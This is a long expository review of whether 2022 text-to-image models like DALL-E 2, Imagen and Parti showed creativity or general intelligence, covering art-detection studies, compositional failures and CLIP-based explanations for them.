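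The claim that creative work needs general intelligence has academic support. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) describes a test that the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed in 2014. A judge asks a machine for a certain kind of work that meets conditions the judge chooses. The machine passes if the result satisfies the judge and a referee agrees that the request was realistic for an average person. Riedl regarded this as a test of human-level intelligence because creative tasks draw on a wide range of human abilities.

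Riedl's test is demanding mainly because the judge can ask for anything, such as a comic strip that explains a pun or a drawing of a clock whose gears could turn. DALL-E 2 would have failed the test with a determined judge, just as it failed on most of the prompts that Marcus, Davis and Aaronson chose.

Gajewska asked 46 Polish master's students of cognitive science or computer science to tell pictures by DALL-E 2 from human works, and to rate how much they liked a few examples. In some conditions they did no better than chance, and they liked the AI pictures about as much as the human ones. Gajewska concluded that such systems can meet the criteria of creative intelligence. But the students did not choose what the model drew, because Gajewska used pictures that OpenAI had already posted on social media and chose human works to match. The test therefore left out the open-ended requests that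 were Riedl's reason for linking creativity to general intelligence.

Whether image models "do creative work" depends on what the phrase covers. An illustrator reads a brief, finds out what the picture is for, decides what to show, draws it and revises it. DALL-E 2 did the drawing, and its user did most of the rest. If creative work means producing an attractive picture, the 2022 models clearly did it, but there is little reason to think that this requires general intelligence. If it means the illustrator's whole job, general intelligence may well be necessary, but the models didn't do the whole job. An argument that the models' creative work was evidence of progress toward general AI has to use the phrase in the same sense throughout.

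The main rival conclusion is that making pictures never needed general intelligence. DALL-E 2 could paint a convincing oil portrait of a dog but couldn't hold a conversation or do someone's accounts. It is much simpler to suppose that painting doesn't require those abilities than that DALL-E 2 had them but couldn't use them. People had assumed that painting needed general intelligence because every skilled painter they knew of was a person, with a person's other abilities.

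The pictures can count as progress on the skills they required, such as combining ideas on request, but they are weak evidence about the other skills a general AI would need.

### Why making pictures was easier than it looked

Many different pictures can usually satisfy the same prompt. A Platformer reporter asked DALL-E 2 for a cinnamon bun with googly eyes. Some had plastic eyes stuck on, others had eyes formed by gaps in the frosting, and one had eyes made of miniature cinnamon rolls. All of them fit the request, and the variety delighted the reporter.

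Viewers also overlook small errors. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes an AI picture of a ruined gateway that he especially liked. A friend who makes digital art pointed out flaws that Alexander had missed: the ornaments didn't look like anything, the matching disks were different sizes and the arches trailed off halfway. A commenter on the blog suggested that AI art does best at a medium level of detail, as in Impressionism. In a realistic battle scene every hand needs the right number of fingers, and in pixel art a few dots have to make a hand recognizable, but an Impressionist hand can be a smudge.

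Users of text-to-image models usually generate several pictures and pick the best. If each picture independently has a 20% chance of being good enough, the chance that at least one of ten pictures is good enough is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The user can spot a good picture at a glance, so a model that fails four times out of five can still be very useful.

Finally, captioned pictures were plentiful. Irpan contrasted them with datasets for problems such as protein folding and theorem proving, which stay much smaller because specialists have to build them deliberately.

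A long proof or a working program has few of these advantages. Suppose a proof has 500 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins it. The chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to only about 6%. A picture with 500 details and the same error rate would have about five odd details, which most viewers would miss.

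Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar comparison in *Art Isn’t Dead, It’s Just Machine-Generated* (November 2022). They argued that a person has to check that a generated program is correct, which takes nearly as much effort as writing it, and they estimated that Copilot at most doubled productivity. For pictures, they calculated that even an artist charging a very low $10 an image would cost about ten thousand times as much as a model. They predicted that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers.

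There is some evidence for the prediction about artists. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025) mentions a study that found significantly fewer job postings for writing and image creation on freelance platforms after ChatGPT and image generators arrived. The prediction that programmers would be safe for much longer looks weaker, because AI systems have since become good at writing programs and proofs.

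Strict correctness makes automatic checking possible, though Appenzeller and colleagues treated it only as an obstacle. In the example of the 500-step proof, a thousand attempts would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and proof-checking software could find a correct proof without human help. A developer can also train a model on the attempts that pass. Irpan doubted in 2022 that models were good enough to learn from their own outputs, but a reliable checker makes this much easier by removing the bad ones. No such checker exists for beauty. The features that made pictures an early success therefore don't show that proofs and programs had to come much later.

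### Attractive, original and intentional

People who disagree about whether image models are creative often have different qualities in mind, such as attractiveness, originality or intent. A picture can have some of these without the others.

The best argument for calling the models creative is their output. Boden's definition of creativity requires novelty and value, and many of the pictures have both. In the 2022 essay *Hello DALL-E!*, Kiai, a doctoral student who had tried DALL-E 2, was most impressed that the model could respond to requests that were never in its training data. Kiai compared this to Noam Chomsky's observation that children produce sentences they have never heard. The pictures can also include inventive details. When Kiai asked for zebra finches at a farmer's market in the style of a Japanese print, one picture showed the birds eating a lunch of finch-sized fish, which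 the prompt hadn't mentioned.

Kiai nevertheless concluded that AI pictures are "artifice, not art," because they lack original intent, and compared them to forgeries. It seemed wrong to Platformer's reporter to call probabilistic guesses creative, but the pictures affected him the way truly creative work does.

Another objection is that the models borrow styles without developing their own. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that Van Gogh, if asked to paint a shopping mall, would find a new way of painting to suit the place, while a model would apply the brushwork he had developed for 19th-century France. The same commenter admitted that plenty of technically skilled human artists also repeat other people's ideas. Most working illustrators would also fail a test of originality that required inventing a style.

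*Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate having ideas from drawing them. The team showed 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who imagined pictures based on the shapes and drew one for each. An image model, SDXL, drew pictures from the same shapes, both with and without a human participant's idea in the prompt. 255 people rated the drawings for originality, vividness and other qualities without knowing who or what had made them.

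The artists scored highest. SDXL, a 2023 image model, scored about the same as the non-artists when it had a human idea to work from, and clearly worst when it didn't. The artists led the unaided model by more than twice as much as they led the non-artists. Since the model and the shapes were the same in both conditions, much of the unaided model's weakness was in deciding what to draw. SDXL has no language model to plan the picture, so the result may not hold for newer systems that have one.

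The ability to decide what is worth making matters more to the argument about general AI than intention in Kiai's sense. Whether a machine can mean something by a picture is a philosophical question that may have no practical consequences. A system that could find worthwhile goals without help would be useful in science and business as well as art. The image models of 2022 left the choice of goals to their users.

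### Can people tell AI art from human art?

In autumn 2024, Alexander asked his readers to classify 50 pictures as human-made or AI-generated. The 24 human works ranged from 15th-century paintings to recent digital art, and the 26 AI pictures came mainly from hobbyists. He left out AI pictures with obvious defects, such as garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided the typical DALL-E style. He also avoided human works with features that AI couldn't easily copy, such as complicated poses.

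About 11,000 people took part. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who also hated AI art averaged 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right, which is almost impossible by luck even with so many participants, so the pictures did contain clues that some people could see. Many others relied on style, and tended to take Impressionist paintings for human work and digital images for AI.

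Later studies with other pictures found even lower scores. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used difficult photographs and Midjourney imitations of them. *Judging AI-generated paintings* (Huang, Shen and Gan, 2026) paired six well-documented paintings with versions made by Stable Diffusion 3.5. *An eye for AI*, a survey of US adults, used ten artworks, half by DALL-E.

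| Study | People | Material | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | About 11,000 | 50 artworks | 60.6% on average |
| Pavão | 165 | Photographs | 54% |
| Huang and colleagues | 356 | 6 pairs of paintings | 54.9% |
| *An eye for AI* | 406 | 10 artworks | 53.5% |

The averages depend heavily on which pictures the researchers chose. In two of Huang and colleagues' six pairs, most people picked the human painting as the AI one. Evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) tested more than 4,000 professional artists and found that they did much better than non-artists, who generally couldn't tell the difference. In Huang and colleagues' study, only the group with some art background beat chance, and accuracy didn't rise steadily with training. *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (van Hees et al., 2023) found no significant link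 between experience in art and the ability to spot pictures by DALL-E 2.

Alexander suggested that AI artists had passed the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. But Turing's judges could ask follow-up questions, while people looking at finished pictures could not. As some of Alexander's readers objected, people had also selected the AI pictures twice, when the hobbyists chose what to submit and when Alexander chose among the submissions. The test measured what a skilled person can get out of an image generator, so it is a fair test of the generator as a tool but a poor one of its intelligence.

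Fooling people is also a low standard for art. Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, points out that Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers deceived experts at the time, although even a mediocre critic can now see how inferior they are. Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, relays the blunter objection that people like AI pictures because they are kitsch and people like kitsch.

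*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the largest analysis of this kind of judgment, examined 542,208 individual answers from Alexander's own data. Participants judged AI pictures to be human-made 42% of the time and human pictures 63% of the time. They called their own favorite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants said the same of those pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was about the same whether the favorite was made by a person or by AI. Even among participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it.

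Chen and colleagues consider one explanation, that people treat their enjoyment of a picture as evidence of a human mind behind it. The data can't rule out the reverse, that people enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it, especially since participants named their favorite after judging all the pictures. If the first explanation is right, many viewers were making a version of the argument from creativity, inferring from a picture's beauty that a mind like their own had made it. That inference would have misled them in Alexander's test, where AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favorites but only 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged.

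## Compositional failures shown in 2022

The text-to-image models of 2022 could usually draw the objects in a prompt, but they often combined them wrongly. These were failures of compositionality, the way a phrase's meaning depends on its words and how grammar combines them. "An astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words but describe different scenes, so a model that ignored word order would draw the same picture for both.

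### Types of failure

The examples below come from Saharia and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Marcus, and Marcus and colleagues.

| Type | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | "A black apple and a green backpack" | DALL-E 2 generally had trouble putting each color on the right object |
| Spatial relation | "two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls" | Parti got the positions wrong in all four published images |
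| Agent relation | "A horse riding an astronaut" | All four of Imagen's published attempts were wrong |
| Number | "ten red apples" | Parti's eight top-ranked images had 6 to 11 apples, and only one had ten |
| Negation | "a plate that has no bananas on it" | Parti drew bananas |
| Omitted object | A tomato on a pumpkin on a kitchen stool | Eight of DALL-E 2's ten images lacked the tomato or the pumpkin |

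A picture doesn't always show which kind of error the model made. When DALL-E 2 was asked for a red cube on top of a blue one and drew the blue cube on top, it might have swapped the colors or the positions. The cubes are otherwise identical, so both mistakes give the same picture.

Some errors fall outside these types. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on 17 prompts with a word or phrase that has two meanings, generating 12 images for each. For "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium," 11 of the 12 images showed both kinds of bat, though a person reading the sentence would settle on one meaning. Across all the prompts, about 80% of the images showed both meanings. The prompts were chosen to produce this effect, so ambiguous words in general probably caused it less often.

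### Fourteen difficult prompts

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson designed their fourteen prompts to test what they guessed were DALL-E 2's weak points. They ran three candidate prompts through Google's image search to see how easily they could find matching pictures, then dropped two and changed the third. DALL-E 2 rejected a prompt about a tug-of-war, probably because it contained the word "war," so they described the game without naming it.

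The table lists shortened prompts and the number of images that fully match each one, based on Marcus and colleagues' comments. It gives a range where the comments are unclear.

| Prompt | Right out of ten | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A flowered red basketball in front of a blue one with a similar pattern | 1 | Most images left something out |
| A red ball on a blue pyramid, which is behind a car that is above a toaster | 0 | No image had the whole arrangement |
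| Barefoot Lincoln touching his toes while Washington, in boots, does chin-ups | 0 | Nobody did chin-ups |
| Supreme Court justices fielding at baseball while the FBI bats | 0 | Mostly official-looking people, some with bats |
| A donkey and an octopus pulling a rope while a cat jumps over it | 0 | At most one relation was right |
| A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring | 0–1 | Eight images had a ring, one of them with seven pieces |
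| A tomato on a pumpkin on a stool, with a fork in the pumpkin, seen from above | 0–1 | The viewpoint was right, but objects were missing |
| An elephant behind a tree, with its trunk on one side and back legs on the other | 1 | The elephant was behind the tree in five images |
| A man standing in a maple's shadow on a January afternoon | 0 | The man was never in the tree's shadow |
| An old man talking to his parents | 0 | No image showed two people older than he was |
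| Milk in three sizes of container, one size per shelf | 0 | The relative sizes were wrong |
| A couple in evening wear in a downpour without umbrellas | 6 | Two images had umbrellas |
| Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter | 0 | No image had a giant coin |
| Wild turkeys seen through a screen door | 0–2 | Two images suggested a screen, but none clearly showed a door |

The paper counts five prompts as having at least one correct image, without listing them. The basketballs, the elephant and the couple clearly qualify, so the other two must come from the borderline cases. In one of these, the image shows seven pieces of pear but seems to contain more fruit than one pear could supply. The score therefore depends on how strictly someone reads the prompts.

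When a prompt named only two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew them all. A requested property usually appeared too, though not necessarily on the right object. DALL-E 2 had more trouble getting several relations right at once. Every picture for the rope prompt had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none showed more than one of the relations it described.

Not every failure was compositional. The prompt about the old man tested common sense, because a reader has to infer that his parents are even older. The maple prompt also required an inference, and DALL-E 2 correctly drew the tree bare, as a New England maple would be in January. In the same pictures, it failed to put the man in the tree's shadow, although that detail was explicit in the prompt.

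Marcus and colleagues reran the prompt about the couple, asking for an oil painting, and five of the ten images were right. On a third run, with the same or nearly the same caption as the second, only two were right. A count from a single batch of ten is therefore a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds.

### Why the scoring rule matters

If each image is independently right with probability p, at least one of ten is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, and all ten are right with probability p^10.

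| Probability that one image is right | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 65% | One in ten billion |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Practically 100% | 35% |

If a model generates ten images per prompt and gets one image in ten right, it will solve about two-thirds of prompts when one correct image is enough, and essentially none when all ten must be correct. To solve half of its prompts, it needs to get about 7% of images right under the first rule and about 93% under the second.

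There are also several accurate ways to report DALL-E 2's results on the fourteen prompts. It solved 36% of them if one good image out of ten was enough, and none if all ten had to be good. Of the 140 individual images, counting only the first run for the couple, between 8 and 12 were right, or 6% to 9%.

The formula overstates the benefit of extra attempts when a model misreads a prompt the same way each time. Most of DALL-E 2's correct images came from one prompt, which suggests that some prompts were much harder for it than others. Ten failures also don't prove that a model can't draw a scene, because they can happen by chance.

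Marcus and colleagues thought the right measure depended on the use. They would judge an artist's tool by its best image but apply a much stricter standard to safety-critical work. Judging by the best image assumes that someone is there to recognize it. A system working without supervision would have to get the request right the first time or detect its own mistakes.

### A controlled test of simple relations

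Several of the fourteen prompts asked for many things at once, which could explain some of the failures. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested whether DALL-E 2 could depict a single basic relation between two things. They took 15 relations from research on human cognition, where some evidence suggests that people learn many relations early and perceive them quickly. Eight were physical, such as one thing being in, on or under another, and seven were actions by an agent, such as touching, pushing or helping.

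In a 2022 study, researchers wrote five prompts for each of 15 relations and collected 18 images per prompt. Then 169 people judged whether the 1,350 images matched their prompts. On average, they judged that 22.2% did. The rate was 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for relations involving agents.

The rate also varied greatly within a single relation. People accepted 87% of the images for a child touching a bowl, but only 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. If DALL-E 2 could depict touching in general, changing the nouns should have mattered much less. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary picture of a child with a bowl will often show contact whether or not the model used the verb, but this also suggests that some of the successes came from familiar scenes. Likewise, DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but had trouble when the prompt reversed their roles.

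These prompts were short and grammatically simple, so length can't explain the failures. Many of the combinations were unusual, though, so 22% doesn't show how often DALL-E 2 satisfied ordinary requests. Imagen's alignment score on COCO, which nearly equaled that of real photographs, came from captions of everyday scenes.

The average also doesn't show how many prompts a user could solve by generating more images. If every prompt had a 22% success rate, ten images would include a correct one 92% of the time. If half the prompts had a 44% rate and the other half never worked, the average would be the same, but ten images would include a correct one for only about half the prompts. The study's fixed set of prompts made later comparisons possible, and *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reused it, with slight changes to 25 prompts, to test DALL-E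 3.

### Trials by a determined user

*What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (Swimmer963, 2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes dozens of hours spent trying different wordings to get particular pictures. Swimmer963 wanted illustrations for fan fiction and found that the main obstacle was scenes with two specific characters. DALL-E 2 could give one character a list of traits, but it mixed up the traits of two. For example, it could draw Captain America and Iron Man separately but tended to blend them when they appeared together.

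Swimmer963 suspected that the model kept track of "two characters" and a separate list of traits, which it then assigned mostly at random. This would explain why it could handle characters who differed in only one way. If a prompt asks for one person with red hair and one with blue, either assignment produces a correct picture, so a model could pass this simple test of attribute binding without linking traits to particular characters. If the characters differ in k traits and each is assigned at random, the chance that the traits are grouped correctly is (1/2)^(k−1), which is one-half for two traits and one-eighth for four.

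DALL-E 2 had little trouble with objects by themselves. Given a list of eight, including a ceiling fan, a rug and a desk, it consistently drew at least seven and arranged them sensibly in a room, though the prompt hadn't mentioned one. But when Swimmer963 selected the computer in one of these pictures and asked the editing tool to make it levitate, the fan and the box levitated instead. Colors also spread to other parts of the picture, so a prompt for a girl with pink hair was likely to produce pink clothes or pink walls too.

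Unusual combinations often turned into more familiar ones. Swimmer963 asked DALL-E 2 for a dress made of plush Kermit the Frog toys and repeatedly got a Kermit toy wearing a dress. Half an hour of rewording failed to produce two dogs in Roman uniforms on a pirate ship, looking at New York through a spyglass. The model would draw the dogs with their uniforms and spyglasses, or the ship with the city, but not everything together.

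Swimmer963 didn't record success rates, so these trials can't show how common each error was. They do show that rewording a prompt didn't always work, even for someone motivated to make the model succeed. In a different kind of failure, no description got DALL-E 2 to draw an Otto bicycle, apparently because it hadn't learned what one looks like. More training pictures might fix that without improving its ability to interpret how words combine.

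### Errors the developers reported

Critics and developers both documented these problems. Ramesh and colleagues published DALL-E 2's failures with the red and blue cubes and reported that GLIDE, its predecessor, did better. Saharia and colleagues also found GLIDE considerably better than DALL-E 2 at assigning colors.

Google acknowledged that neither Imagen nor Parti could reliably produce a requested number of objects or put them in specified positions. As prompts grew more complex, both models left out details or added unrequested ones. *Human Evaluation of Text to Image Models* (Petsiuk et al., 2022), which reported 3,600 ratings of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, also described prompts with many objects, attributes and relationships as still difficult for the field.

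The most detailed account came from Yu and colleagues, who listed 19 kinds of error in Parti's pictures. Some had little to do with compositionality, such as cropping too closely or missing the deeper features of cubism. Those that did were often quite specific:

- Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but it almost always failed when a prompt gave separate numbers for two kinds.
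- It was inconsistent about which object was above another, and usually random about left and right.
- It tended to draw anything the prompt mentioned, including things the prompt said were absent.
- A color given for one object often spread to others, so baseballs next to tennis balls could turn yellow.
- Similar objects could merge. Asked for the Great Pyramid in front of Mount Everest, Parti sometimes drew a hybrid of the two.
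- Two animals in one prompt could exchange details, as when it combined a cream-colored labradoodle with a white cat with black-tipped ears.

Yu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate errors, and many came from batches that also contained good pictures. The list therefore shows what could go wrong but not how often. The team reported, however, that every kind of error became more likely as prompts grew more complex.

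The same was true when the team tried to build up an elaborate scene with a sloth and a Volkswagen van. The model could draw either one alone with several details. When the team combined them, the van sometimes disappeared, and a cityscape meant for its side ended up in the background. Replacing the cityscape with flowers produced a strong picture. This kind of change is useful to an illustrator who can accept the substitution, but it alters the request to suit the model.

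### The horse riding an astronaut

The best-known dispute over a compositional failure began in May 2022, when Google published Imagen. OpenAI had made an astronaut on horseback a symbol of DALL-E 2's abilities, and Imagen drew one too. But Marcus pointed out on Twitter that all four of Imagen's published attempts at the reverse, a horse riding an astronaut, had failed. Four attempts by another model had also failed.

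Marcus collected several explanations from defenders of the technology. The AI researcher Joscha Bach jokingly suggested that Imagen might have had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, argued that Imagen had rejected the scene because it had acquired some common sense. Gašper Beguš, a professor at Berkeley, wondered whether it had learned which arrangements are usual in the world. Someone else said the training images' labels were at fault.

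On 25 May, Behnam Neyshabur (2022), a scientist at Google, posted on Twitter that small changes to the prompt helped produce correct pictures of a horse riding an astronaut. The wording "a horse riding on back of an astronaut" made a correct picture more likely, and with "on shoulders of" instead, almost all the images were correct. He thought the second wording worked better because people often use "on back of" for ordinary horse riding. He admitted that needing to reword the prompt was not ideal but asked critics to acknowledge the progress.

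Marcus took the successful rewording as proof that Imagen could draw the scene, so the fault had to lie in how it connected language to images. The rewording also made him doubt the model's success with an astronaut riding a horse, because something close to keyword matching could have produced that image.

### Was the fault in the language?

The rewording showed that Imagen could draw a horse on top of an astronaut. The model may still have been strongly biased toward putting the rider on the horse, since clearer wording can overcome such a bias.

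An example with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen. Suppose that among pictures of an astronaut and a horse, the astronaut is on top 1,000 times as often as the horse, and that the model treats the plain wording as 50 times more likely to accompany a picture with the horse on top. The odds are still 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1, in favor of the astronaut on top, so the model nearly always draws the wrong scene even though word order influenced it. If "on shoulders of" counts as 20,000 to 1 evidence for the horse on top, the odds become 20 to 1 in favor of the right scene, with no change in the model's drawing ability or its expectation.

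On this account, Imagen would still have a weakness in language, because the plain prompt is grammatically unambiguous and someone who understood it would give its wording far more weight than 50 to 1. But the weakness would be partial, and the model would be doing more than matching keywords. This prompt may have been particularly difficult because "horse riding" is also the usual name for people riding horses.

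Yu and colleagues found Parti "very resistant" to drawing a horse riding an astronaut, and classified the problem as a strong visual prior rather than a failure of language. They got the horse on top only by avoiding the word "riding" and asking for something like a horse sitting on an astronaut's shoulders. Even then, most of the pictures were wrong. Some put the astronaut back on the horse, and others put a horse on an astronaut but added a second astronaut on the horse. The clearer wording should have worked much better if the original wording had been the only problem, so the visual prior also mattered, at least in Parti's case.

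A better test of Marcus's view would use scenes in which both arrangements are equally familiar. A model that follows the grammar should then do well, while one that ignores it should be right about half the time. Parti's results for left and right were usually random, which resembles the second pattern. DALL-E 2's trouble with red and blue cubes also fits that pattern, because there is little reason to expect either color on top.

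There is less evidence on Imagen itself. Marcus cited a prompt from a Berkeley laboratory that specified a stack made of a red cone, a gray cube and a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen drew the red cone and the green cube correctly but left out the gray cube and turned the blue cylinder into a cube. A tendency to draw familiar scenes can hardly explain those errors, though this was a single trial.

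Marcus's broader claim that these models handled sentence structure poorly therefore has good support, but the horse and astronaut prompt is not the best evidence for it. That prompt combined the models' weakness in language with an unusually strong bias toward showing the astronaut on the horse, and the successful rewording could not separate the two effects.

Marcus also wrote that nobody yet knew how to build a system that derives the meaning of a whole sentence from its parts and its syntax. A program called WordsEye had done roughly this in 2001 for a narrow range of scenes. According to Yu and colleagues, it analyzed the grammar of a prompt, converted the result into a description of the scene and placed 3D models to match. It could precisely handle numbers, negation, relative sizes and positions, such as a ten-foot cat standing five feet behind a man. Its range of subjects and visual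 quality were far below Parti's, but the 2022 models had not combined their much greater breadth with its precision.

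## Why the models confused attributes and relations

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these failures. One is that the text encoder, the part of the model that turns the prompt into numbers, fails to preserve which words go together. Another is that the training pictures show some arrangements far more often than others. The third, from Gary Marcus, is that the models have no step that works out a sentence's grammar. More than one could contribute to the same wrong picture, but they imply different things about what larger or better-trained models would get right.

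### What a CLIP embedding leaves out

DALL-E 2 generates images from embeddings produced by another model, CLIP. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that these embeddings do not explicitly bind attributes to objects, and that this caused the confusion. For "a red cube on top of a blue cube," an embedding might record that the picture contains red, blue, cubes and a stack, but not which cube is red.

The way CLIP learns makes this plausible. Each training step uses a batch of captioned images, and CLIP has to match every image with its own caption. If s_ij is the scaled similarity between image i and caption j, the penalty for image i is

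loss_i = −log( e^(s_ii) / Σ_j e^(s_ij) )

The penalty is close to zero when the image's own caption scores far above all the others in the batch. For a picture of a red cube on top of a blue cube, most of the other captions will be about unrelated things, such as dogs, beaches or kitchens. An encoder that only lists a picture's contents can rule these out. It fails to single out the right caption only if the batch also includes "a blue cube on top of a red cube," which lists the same contents.

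A batch will rarely contain both a caption and its swapped version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch has 30,000 captions and that one caption in ten million describes the swapped cubes. About 0.3% of batches will then include the swapped caption. In those batches, an encoder that can't tell the two captions apart incurs a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. Ignoring word order therefore adds only about 0.002 to the average loss, so training puts almost no pressure on the encoder to learn it.

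*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models need word order to match images with captions. Shuffling the words in two standard collections of captions made most of the tested models only slightly worse at the task. Cutting the images into pieces and rearranging them also made little difference. CLIP could therefore do well at its training task while ignoring much of the structure of sentences and scenes.

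### How decoding swaps the colors

DALL-E 2's decoder learns to draw images from their CLIP embeddings. If stacks with red on top and stacks with blue on top have nearly the same embedding, the training data pairs that embedding with both arrangements. At best, the decoder can then draw each arrangement about as often as it appeared in training.

When a diffusion model swaps the colors of a stacked red cube and blue cube, it usually produces a clean picture rather than a purple blur because it builds the image in steps. While the image is still pure noise, the network's best estimate is roughly an average of the two arrangements, red on top and blue on top. Random variation then makes one cube slightly redder, the next estimate builds on that difference, and the picture settles into one arrangement. Image quality therefore doesn't indicate whether the colors are in the right place.

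Ramesh and colleagues tested their suspicion on pictures that were difficult in this respect. They encoded the pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them from the embeddings. In two of the three published examples, the reconstructions mixed up the colors of two objects. In the third, they did not reliably preserve the objects' relative sizes. The test began with a picture instead of a prompt, so a misread sentence can't explain the errors.

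Three hand-picked examples can't show how often this happened. The decoder also received both the caption and the embedding, so it could in principle have used the caption to correct the colors. But the team blanked out the caption in half of the training examples and the embedding in only a tenth, which may have taught the decoder to rely mainly on the embedding.

### Tests of CLIP and word order

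*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a more systematic test, was published on almost the same day that DALL-E 2 was announced. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants." A model scores all four pairings of image and caption. It passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for each image, and the image test if it scores the right image higher for each caption. It passes the group test if it passes both.

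| Test | CLIP | Random scores | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.75% | 25% | 89.5% |
| Image | 10.5% | 25% | 88.5% |
| Group | 8% | 16.67% | 85.5% |

The text and image tests each require two correct choices, so random scores pass each test a quarter of the time. The group test requires both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones, which happens in one in six random orderings. CLIP can do worse than chance because it often scores the same image higher for both captions, which always fails the image test.

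The detailed results fit the idea that CLIP treats a caption as a list of words. In 26 items, the swap often changed the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present." CLIP passed the text test on 81% of these, a slightly higher rate than people achieved. When the swap affected only relational words such as verbs, adjectives and prepositions, CLIP passed 23%, below chance.

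Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5% of the items also require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a much larger set of simple choices. In one type, the model had to choose whether a picture showed "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door." CLIP got 62% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model, BLIP, got 88% right, so the weakness isn't common to every model that learns from captioned images.

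Some evidence suggests that CLIP registers relations a little. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* compared CLIP's scores for DALL-E 2's images with people's judgments of whether the images showed the requested relation. Across 75 prompts, the correlation was 0.39. Part of this correlation could arise simply because an image that lacks one of the objects should get a low score from both CLIP and people.

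### A later correction

A model can fail to match captions with images even if its embeddings contain the necessary information. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the color of a particular object from the CLIP embedding of a scene with two objects. On computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time for image embeddings and 100% for text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing. On the same scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colors swapped only 56% of the time.

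Koishigarina and colleagues concluded that each embedding records which object has which color, but that the text and image embeddings record it in ways that don't align. A simple linear adjustment to the text embeddings made matching text to images more accurate. The probe results are somewhat less striking than the comparison with guessing suggests, because probes still reached 66% for images and 85% for text on encoders the team had trained to recognize attributes without linking them to objects.

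This changes the explanation of DALL-E 2's errors. The model converts a text embedding into an image embedding before it draws anything, and a mismatch between the two could garble the colors in that step. But a mismatch can't explain the errors in the reconstruction test, which used only image embeddings. There, the decoder may have failed to use information that a purpose-built probe can extract, or the pictures may have been unusually hard for CLIP.

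On either version of this explanation, enlarging the part of the model that draws the image should help little if the text it receives is unclear. Collecting more captioned images of the same kind shouldn't help much either. Winoground offers some support for this, since CLIP trained on 400 million images but scored lower on the group test than VinVL, which trained on fewer than 2 million. A better text encoder, or training that penalizes swapped captions, should produce a large improvement. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP this second way, adding captions with reordered words as wrong answers, and it became significantly better at attributes and relations.

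### How often the training data show a scene

DALL-E 2 did much better with a child touching a bowl than with a monkey touching an iguana, but OpenAI had not released its training data, so nobody outside the company could check how often either scene appeared in it.

Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 because its training data were public. They used software to search about 1.3 billion captions for combinations of subject, verb and object, such as dog, chase, ball. They selected 769 combinations that someone could draw, including reversed versions such as a ball chasing a dog, and generated one image for each. Five people rated how well each image matched its prompt, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

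The table shows the average change in rating when a combination or its reverse was ten times as common in the captions. The analysis held constant how often each word appeared in other combinations.

| Prompts | Combination ten times as common | Reverse ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse never found in captions | +0.31 | Not applicable |
| Prompt never found in captions | Not applicable | −0.06 (not significant) |
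| Both found, prompt is the commoner order | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both found, prompt is the rarer order | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Common combinations produced better images. Of the 26 prompts that appeared more than 100 times and whose reverse never appeared, 18 produced a successful image, meaning an average rating above 0.75. In a sample of six failed images for rare combinations, five lacked either the subject or the object. Failures for common combinations more often included both but showed them in a more usual relation than the one requested.

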